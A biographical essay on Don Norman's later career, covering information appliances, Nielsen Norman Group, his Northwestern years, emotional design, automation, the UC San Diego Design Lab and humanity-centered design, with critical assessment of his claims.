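Norman went next to Hewlett-Packard, where he headed the Appliance Design Center in the consumer products group. An information appliance is a simple device for one kind of task, such as an electronic address book. Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project, had coined the term in 1978. Everyone Norman met before joining seemed to share his enthusiasm for appliances but, according to Durham (1998), in *Science of the appliance*, Norman then discovered that they were the only half-dozen enthusiasts in a company with more than 100 divisions. He left in 1998, after about a year, and published *The Invisible Computer*, a book that makes the case for appliances.

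*Growing Up*, the second chapter of Norman (1998), begins with Gertrude, the financial manager of his psychology department, who hated computers and refused to use the one in his laboratory. Then she bought an Apple II to run VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, because it could recalculate a budget whenever the professors changed their minds. She put up with a difficult machine because nothing else could do the job. The story is a reasonable illustration, but Norman has misremembered at least part of it. He places it in the early 1970s, when he was chair, but he became chair in 1974, Apple did not sell the Apple II until 1977, and VisiCalc came out in 1979, the year after he stepped down.

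Norman took the book's main theory from two business writers, Clayton Christensen and Geoffrey Moore. At first a new technology does less than people need, so its few buyers want more power and features and will tolerate high prices and poor design. Once it does enough for most people, further improvements matter less, and the much larger group of later buyers wants convenience, reliability and a good price. Watches have been through this change. An ordinary one is accurate to within one or two seconds a day. That is accurate enough for most people, so they choose a watch for its looks or prestige, and some of the most expensive watches keep worse time than cheap ones.

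Good design can therefore come too early. The Xerox Star of 1981, the first commercial computer with a graphical interface, was so well designed that Apple and Microsoft built on its principles. But it was expensive and very slow, and it had no spreadsheet. When Norman and his students studied people who used it at work, one user joked that you could brew a pot of coffee while waiting for the computer to answer a request for help. Norman concluded that a mature product must balance technology, marketing and user experience, and that development should start with users' needs and end with engineering.

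He thought the personal computer could not make this change. Companies earned money by selling new versions of their software, and each version had to do everything the last one did and more, so the machine could only become more complicated. He proposed dividing its work among appliances that would exchange information automatically. He compared the computer to his Swiss Army knife, which did many things but none of them as well as a separate tool. He told an audience in London that people would use their computers less and less, and that "at some point you will just stop using it".

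Smartphones instead combined many devices into one. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, phones replaced the address book, the music player, the camera, the navigation device and much else. Norman had expected later buyers to want convenience, but he underestimated how inconvenient it would be to buy, charge and carry many gadgets. The weak step in his argument was concluding that simple tasks needed separate devices. A phone can work like a set of appliances because an app can fill the screen with the controls for one job and then make way for another, which a pocketknife cannot do.

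Other parts of the forecast were more accurate. In 1995 Norman imagined an address book that would automatically update the one at home, and phones now do this. He also expected people to read novels on a device the size of a paperback within ten years, and Amazon released its Kindle after twelve. But manufacturers still sell more than 200 million personal computers a year, and the appliance companies that Norman advised mostly did badly. His curriculum vitae lists one of them, Weave Innovations, as "ceased operation". Norman had expected a huge market, but had told Fellows, a technology reporter, that it would take many years of small profit margins to develop.

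### Nielsen Norman Group

In 1998 Norman founded Nielsen Norman Group, a consulting firm, with Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist who had become frustrated at Sun Microsystems. They wanted to talk to the senior managers of large companies, who rarely heard from designers, but at first their customers were mostly start-ups, some of which paid in stock. Today the firm sells training courses, consulting and research reports. Its best-known research includes eye-tracking studies in which people often read web pages in a rough F shape, looking across the top, then partway across lower down, and then down the left side.

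Nielsen had long argued for quick, cheap tests. The researcher asks one person at a time to do a realistic task, such as finding and ordering a particular product on a website, and to think aloud while doing it. The researcher watches where the person gets stuck and does not help. To decide how many people to test, Nielsen used a simple model. If each participant has a chance L of running into a given problem, then n participants will on average reveal this share of the problems:

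share found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

Across a number of projects, Nielsen found an average L of 31 percent. At that rate, five people reveal 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, of the problems. He therefore advised a company that could afford 15 participants to run three tests with five people each and fix the design between tests, because a redesign can introduce new problems. The advice depends heavily on L, which might be only 10 percent on a large website whose visitors all do different things. Five people would then reveal about 41 percent of the problems. A small test also cannot show how common a problem is among all users.

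Bruce Tognazzini, who had worked on Apple's early interfaces, joined Nielsen Norman Group as a principal in 2000. Norman became emeritus in 2019 and kept his seat on the board. Nielsen retired from the firm in 2023, and Kara Pernice, an employee since 2000, became chief executive.

### UNext

Norman soon followed one of the firm's clients to the Chicago area for another full-time job. From 1999 to 2001 he was president of Cardean Learning Systems, part of the online education company UNext. UNext sold business courses that it developed with universities including Columbia, Stanford and the University of Chicago. The courses started with a realistic business problem and the material students needed to solve it, instead of lectures. Too few students enrolled, and UNext laid off staff in 2001. Norman says the start-up "failed", though it continued on a smaller scale for some years. He stayed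 in the area and joined Northwestern University.

### "Technology First, Needs Last"

Norman had spent years telling companies to begin with what people need. In *Technology First, Needs Last*, a 2010 essay in the magazine *Interactions*, he argued that this approach does not produce breakthroughs. The essay is about design research, by which he meant studying people, often in their homes and workplaces, to discover needs that a product could meet. He thought it was excellent for improving existing products, but he could not find one revolutionary product that had come from it. He argued that inventors built things such as the airplane, the automobile, the telephone, radio, television, the computer and text messaging because new technology had made them possible, and that people discovered what they needed them for afterward. In his view, most such inventions fail, and design research becomes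 useful once one survives and has to be made cheaper, safer or easier to use.

Many design researchers disliked this conclusion, and there are good objections to it. Most of Norman's examples are older than design research as a profession, so the absence of design research from their history proves little. Inventors also often had a need in mind. Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone while trying to send several messages along one telegraph wire, something telegraph companies badly wanted. VisiCalc is an awkward case for Norman because he had cited it himself to explain the success of the Apple II. Dan Bricklin thought of it at Harvard Business School after seeing how much work it took to correct a table of figures on a blackboard. Norman could reply that Bricklin was a programmer with a problem of his own, not a researcher studying other people, and that the spreadsheet wasn't practical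 until computers were cheap. But if only professional researchers' observations count, his claim is much narrower than it first appears.

Norman refined the argument with Roberto Verganti, an Italian professor of innovation, in *Incremental and Radical Innovation* (2014). They compared human-centered design to climbing a hill blindfolded. The climber feels the ground in each direction, steps wherever it rises, and stops when every direction leads down. The climber reaches the top of that hill but cannot tell whether a higher one is nearby. Similarly, a company that keeps adjusting the buttons on a phone and testing the results may end up with the best possible keypad. It is unlikely to arrive at a touch screen, because a phone with half a keypad and a tiny touch screen would probably do worse in tests than the phone it already has.

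Norman and Verganti described two ways to make a breakthrough product: new technology, as in the 2010 essay, and a change in what a product means to people. The miniskirt needed no new technology, but it gave women's clothing a new meaning. Nintendo's Wii used both. Its motion sensors were new to home game consoles, and they turned a pastime for skilled players into physical play for whole families. This gave designers a larger role than Norman had in 2010, because they could look for new meanings as well as improve existing products. The evidence was still a set of well-known successes that they had picked themselves. They had not counted how often each method had been tried and failed, so they could not show that a company looking for a breakthrough would do better to start with technology than with people.

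## Northwestern, the Design Lab and humanity-centered design, 2001 to 2026

Norman became a professor of computer science at Northwestern in 2001. He had advised the university's Institute for the Learning Sciences from 1989 to 1997. According to *Q&A*, a 2010 profile and interview from Northwestern's McCormick School of Engineering, he was "instrumental" in developing a design curriculum that ran from the freshman year through graduate school.

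In March 2007 Northwestern announced a gift from Gordon and Carole Segal, founders of the furniture chain Crate and Barrel, to set up the Segal Design Institute. Norman directed it with J. Edward Colgate, a mechanical engineer. Dostal (2007) reported in the student newspaper that Norman hoped the institute would help create an undergraduate major in design and offer certificates to students outside engineering. The McCormick School of Engineering's *New Leadership and Structure for the Segal Design Institute*, a 2012 announcement, reported 39 bachelor's degrees in manufacturing and design engineering and 63 certificates in engineering design over the first five years. Enrollment in upper-level courses had more than doubled, to 548 a year. Nearly 300 student teams had built products for people with disabilities, in partnership with a Chicago rehabilitation hospital. Norman had retired about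 two years before the 2012 announcement, so Colgate and others deserve much of the credit.

Norman also co-directed a joint program with Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management, in which students earned a business degree and an engineering degree. The program had trained managers for manufacturing but moved toward designing products and services. Students took courses in design research and finished with a project for an outside organization, such as the Mayo Clinic or Harley-Davidson.

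Norman's curriculum vitae lists his Breed chair in design as 2007–2010 in two places and 2010–2017 in a third. The McCormick School of Engineering also gives 2007–2010. He retired in June 2010, so the later dates are almost certainly a mistake.

### Emotional Design

Some readers of *The Design of Everyday Things* complained that a designer who followed Norman's advice would make usable but ugly products. *Emotional Design* (2004) was partly his answer. He developed its theory with Andrew Ortony and William Revelle, two psychologists at Northwestern, and it divides people's responses to a product into three levels:

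- **Visceral:** the immediate reaction to how something looks, feels or sounds, before any thought about it.
- **Behavioral:** the experience of using it, including whether it works and whether the person feels in control. Norman's earlier books were mostly about this level.
- **Reflective:** what the person thinks about it afterward, including what it means to them and what owning it tells other people.

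One of Norman's examples is a juicer that Philippe Starck designed for the Italian company Alessi. It has a ribbed metal body on three long legs. The cook presses half an orange onto the top, and the juice runs down into a glass underneath. Norman owned a gold-plated version, which came with a warning not to make juice with it because the acid would damage the plating. He gave it no points for behavioral design but full marks for visceral and reflective appeal, and he displayed it in his entrance hall. Norman could easily have criticized such a juicer in *The Design of Everyday Things*, but his new theory could explain why he was glad he had bought it.

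Norman also made the stronger claim that attractive things work better. He began with a 1995 Japanese study in which Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed people 26 layouts for the screen and buttons of a cash machine. People thought the more beautiful layouts would be easier to use, with a correlation of about 0.59. Noam Tractinsky doubted that this would hold in Israel, where he expected people to care less about beauty, but he found an even stronger correlation there.

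In these studies, people rated how easy the machines looked to use, without having to withdraw any money. A correlation of 0.59 also means that differences in beauty account for only about a third (0.59² ≈ 0.35) of the variation in the usability ratings. To argue that attractive machines are also easier to use, Norman relied on other experiments in which people in a good mood solved problems more creatively. He reasoned that someone who likes a machine will be more relaxed, and so will find a way around a small difficulty that would defeat an anxious person. This is plausible, but it is also a reason to be careful with usability tests, since people may forgive a good-looking product for faults that will annoy them later.

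In his last book at Northwestern, *Living with Complexity* (2010), Norman argued against the common advice to keep products simple. He told the McCormick School of Engineering that complexity is in the world and simplicity is "in the head". An airliner's cockpit looks bewildering to a passenger, but many of its controls are repeated. If each of four engines has six controls, the pilot faces 24 but has to learn only six. Pilots need these controls, so the designer's job is to arrange them in a way people can understand.

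### Automation and artificial intelligence

Norman's interest in cockpits dated from his aviation research at UC San Diego. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, published in final form in 1990, Norman (1989) argued that the machines worked well but gave their operators too little information about what they were doing. He was disagreeing with the many specialists who blamed accidents on "overautomation", which they said had turned pilots and plant operators into spectators.

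In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific. The uneven thrust pulled the plane to the right, and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The plane then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Norman wrote that the crew had not had enough time to find the cause. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that they knew the engine had failed, and that the captain was so occupied with it that he did not watch his instruments properly and relied too much on the autopilot. Norman's argument still holds, because the crew could not tell from the engine failure how little correction the autopilot had left.

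Norman asked what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. As the pull grew stronger, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot's only comparable signal was the changing position of the control wheel, which was easy to miss. Norman took part in an informal simulation of another incident, in which a fuel leak had unbalanced a plane. One crew member had read the accident report and still failed to notice the wheel.

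Designers leave out this kind of feedback because the automation works without it. A programmer could easily add a warning for one known problem, such as a fuel leak, but the next emergency would probably involve something else, and cockpits already had too many alarms. Norman wanted machines that could detect anything unusual and report it as a colleague would, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build one. Until someone did, he thought, some systems would be safer with less automation.

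In *The Design of Future Things* (2007), Norman applied the argument to cars and houses. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it behind other traffic. After a long crawl on a crowded highway, a driver may forget it is on, and the car will speed up when the driver turns onto an empty exit ramp. Norman preferred the relationship between a horse and its rider. The rider can hold the reins tightly or let the horse find its own way, and can feel what the horse is doing in either case. In a later essay on automated cars, he criticized states that required a trained driver to sit ready to take over, because that person will stop paying attention after hundreds of uneventful hours. A driver may have only a second to deal with an emergency, while an airline crew may have minutes.

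Norman has been less consistent about recent AI. In *03 Don Norman*, an episode of the podcast Product Powwow recorded in the summer of 2024, he said that "today's AI has no understanding" and makes up its answers by finding the most common next word. He still used it, and had just asked Microsoft Word to shorten a commencement speech, but it cut some parts he considered important. His advice was to trust but verify. He also agreed with the interviewer that new pocket gadgets built around AI would end up as features of the phone. In 1998 he had predicted the opposite for information appliances.

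In Imminent's *Imagination Power*, an undated interview from 2023 or later, Norman expected AI in robot bodies to be "capable of all the things that people do", though without emotions. He said these machines would be collaborators rather than tools. He also called for an end to "the mad rush to build bigger and more expensive systems" and asked developers to slow down so that AI would not destroy humanity.

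These views conflict less than they seem to. On the podcast, Norman was describing the AI of 2024, and he predicted in the same conversation that robots would give AI an understanding of how the world works. But he told Imminent that AI is already "a machine that thinks", which is hard to reconcile with his description of a device that only picks common words. That description was too simple even for 2024. Language models calculate the next word with large neural networks rather than looking up which word most often follows another. Developers train these networks by backpropagation, the method that Rumelhart and Hinton had worked on in San Diego. Without a date for the Imminent interview, it is impossible to tell whether Norman changed his mind or was speaking loosely.

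### The Design Lab

Norman spent the first years after Northwestern writing, lecturing and advising companies and design schools. In 2014 he returned to UC San Diego to direct its new Design Lab. He founded it with Jim Hollan, who had worked with him on the gulfs of execution and evaluation, and Scott Klemmer, a human-computer interaction specialist who had come from Stanford. The Illinois Institute of Technology's profile of Norman describes the lab as a research and teaching unit for "complex sociotechnical issues" such as health care and automation.

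One of its projects studied how pedestrians and cyclists judge what a car is about to do. This matters for automated cars, which may have no driver to make eye contact or wave someone across. In a 2017 paper on how road users behaved at intersections, Malte Risto, Colleen Emmenegger, Hollan and researchers from Nissan reported that drivers communicated through the movement of the car itself. A driver who slowed early or stopped well short of the crosswalk was letting the pedestrian go first, while one who edged forward was claiming the right of way.

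An automated car that brakes smoothly at the last safe moment may therefore obey every rule and still leave a pedestrian unsure whether to cross. The researchers suggested designing such cars to move in ways that people already know how to read. They described what human drivers do but did not test whether pedestrians would be safer if automated cars copied them. Norman did not co-write the study, but he had advised Nissan's research center in Silicon Valley since 2013 and had published a book called *Turn Signals Are the Facial Expressions of Automobiles* in 1992.

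Norman writes in *About Don Norman* that he retired from the lab on December 31, 2020, in "the seventh year of my five-year appointment". He counts this as his fifth retirement.

### DesignX and design education

The lab's interest in health care came from a broader argument Norman was making at the time. In 2014 he and several colleagues proposed DesignX, an approach to large social and technical problems, and the next year he and the Dutch design professor Pieter Jan Stappers developed it in a paper. In a hospital, for example, doctors, nurses, managers, insurers and patients want different things, equipment comes from many manufacturers, and a change in one department can cause trouble in another months later.

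Designers have usually studied a problem, proposed a solution and left others to carry it out. Norman and Stappers thought this was why so many good proposals failed. In a large system, most of the difficulty comes during implementation, because of budgets, politics and established habits, so designers need to stay involved. Norman and Stappers also advised them to work in small steps, an approach the political scientist Charles Lindblom had called "muddling through" in 1959. For example, a hospital that wants to reduce drug errors could start with clearer labels on one ward instead of replacing its whole ordering system at once. It could then watch what the nurses do and extend the change only if it helps, so it would lose very little if the labels failed.

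This advice is in tension with Norman's work with Verganti a year earlier, which had warned that small steps lead only to the best version of an existing design. A hospital that keeps improving its labels might never discover a better way to deliver drugs. There is good reason to accept that risk, because a hospital treating patients cannot undo a failed reorganization as easily as a phone company can withdraw a bad product. DesignX was also not entirely new. In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had described "wicked" planning problems, which have no agreed definition and no final solution.

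Norman thought designers would need a different education to work on hospitals and public services. In a 2010 essay, *Why Design Education Must Change*, he had complained that design schools taught drawing and making but very little about human behavior, technology or how to test a claim. He said designers would try a product on a few people and announce that it worked, without considering their own bias. He did not want them to copy academic psychology, whose experiments are slow and often designed to detect small effects. Designers usually need a large improvement, which a quick test can detect if it is fair.

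Norman and Karel Vredenburg of IBM later started the Future of Design Education initiative. According to Norman, more than 600 people joined to propose a family of curricula from which schools could choose. They proposed that designers of furniture and designers of health services should learn some of the same basics before training separately, as doctors do before they specialize. The initiative's working groups published recommendations in 2023 but could not require schools to adopt them, and design has no equivalent of the licensing boards that hold medical schools to a common standard.

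### Design for a Better World

In October 2021 Norman went to London to receive a medal for design education. He spent three days there with the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, which promotes the reuse of materials, and at the Design Museum, which had just opened an exhibition about waste. Norman calls the visit "critical" to *Design for a Better World* (2023), roughly a third of which is about sustainability. He argues in the book that people designed the economic and industrial systems that are damaging the planet, so people can design better ones. He also blames his own profession, because designers helped companies sell products that customers could not repair and soon threw away.

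The book's remedy is humanity-centered design. Human-centered designers start with the people who will use a product, look for the real problem behind their complaints, treat the parts as one system and improve the result through repeated tests. Norman kept these principles and argued that designers should also consider everyone and everything a product affects, including other living things, over many years. He wanted the work to be done, as he put it in *Announcing the Don Norman Design Award and Summit (DNDA)*, "by and with communities", with professional designers as helpers.

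A coffee machine that uses single-serving capsules shows the difference between human-centered and humanity-centered design. Its designers could follow human-centered design perfectly by watching people make coffee on a busy morning, building a machine with one button and testing it until nobody made a mistake. The owner would be happy, but the used capsules would go into the trash. Designers following humanity-centered design would also consider the metal and plastic in each capsule, the people who live near the landfill and how the machine would be repaired in ten years. They might end up with a less convenient machine with a filter that the owner has to wash.

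The example also points to a weakness in humanity-centered design, which has no equivalent of the usability test. In human-centered design, such a test can settle many arguments by showing whether people can make coffee. When the owner's convenience conflicts with the interests of people near the landfill, or when members of one community disagree, somebody must decide whose interests count for more. That decision is political, and Norman's principles give little guidance on how to make it or on why a company should accept lower profits as a result.

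Others had been developing similar ideas for decades before Norman took them up. Victor Papanek attacked designers for making wasteful and dangerous products in *Design for the Real World* (1971), and Scandinavian researchers designed workplace computer systems together with trade unions in the 1970s. More recently, in *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock called for communities to lead design work and criticized *The Design of Everyday Things* for paying little attention to race, class and gender. Norman mainly brought these ideas to readers who knew him for his writing about everyday objects such as doors and stoves.

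### The Don Norman Design Award

Since the book came out, Norman has spent most of his time on the Don Norman Design Award, a nonprofit founded in 2023. It gives prizes to schools and people early in their careers for humanity-centered work. Entrants must show that they address root causes, consider the wider ecosystem, test and revise their work, and design with communities, according to The Hans India's *Indian Education Innovators Sweep Key Categories at Don Norman Design Awards 2025*. Their projects must also fit the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Three of the 2025 winners were Indian organizations that work to improve teaching in schools.

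The first summit took place in San Diego on November 14 and 15, 2024, while San Diego and Tijuana were jointly World Design Capital, a title the Design Lab had helped them win. The second was in Singapore in November 2025. The organizers scheduled the third for November 14 to 17, 2026, on the campus of the software company Infosys in Mysore, India. In August they extended the deadline for full applications to September 30, according to *Don Norman Design Award 2026 (DNDA26)* (2026), a notice from the Ghanaian university KNUST.

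### Honors

Norman's own honors come from psychology, computing, engineering and design. UC San Diego has also named a chair after him. These are the main awards and degrees, with the dates he gives:

| Year | Honor |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Honorary degree in psychology, University of Padua |
| 2002 | Lifetime achievement award from CHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for human-computer interaction |
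| 2006 | Benjamin Franklin Medal in Computer and Cognitive Science |
| 2006 | Honorary doctorate in industrial design, Delft University of Technology |
| 2011 | Election to the National Academy of Engineering |
| 2016 | Honorary degree in industrial design, University of San Marino |
| 2021 | Sir Misha Black Medal for distinguished service to design education |
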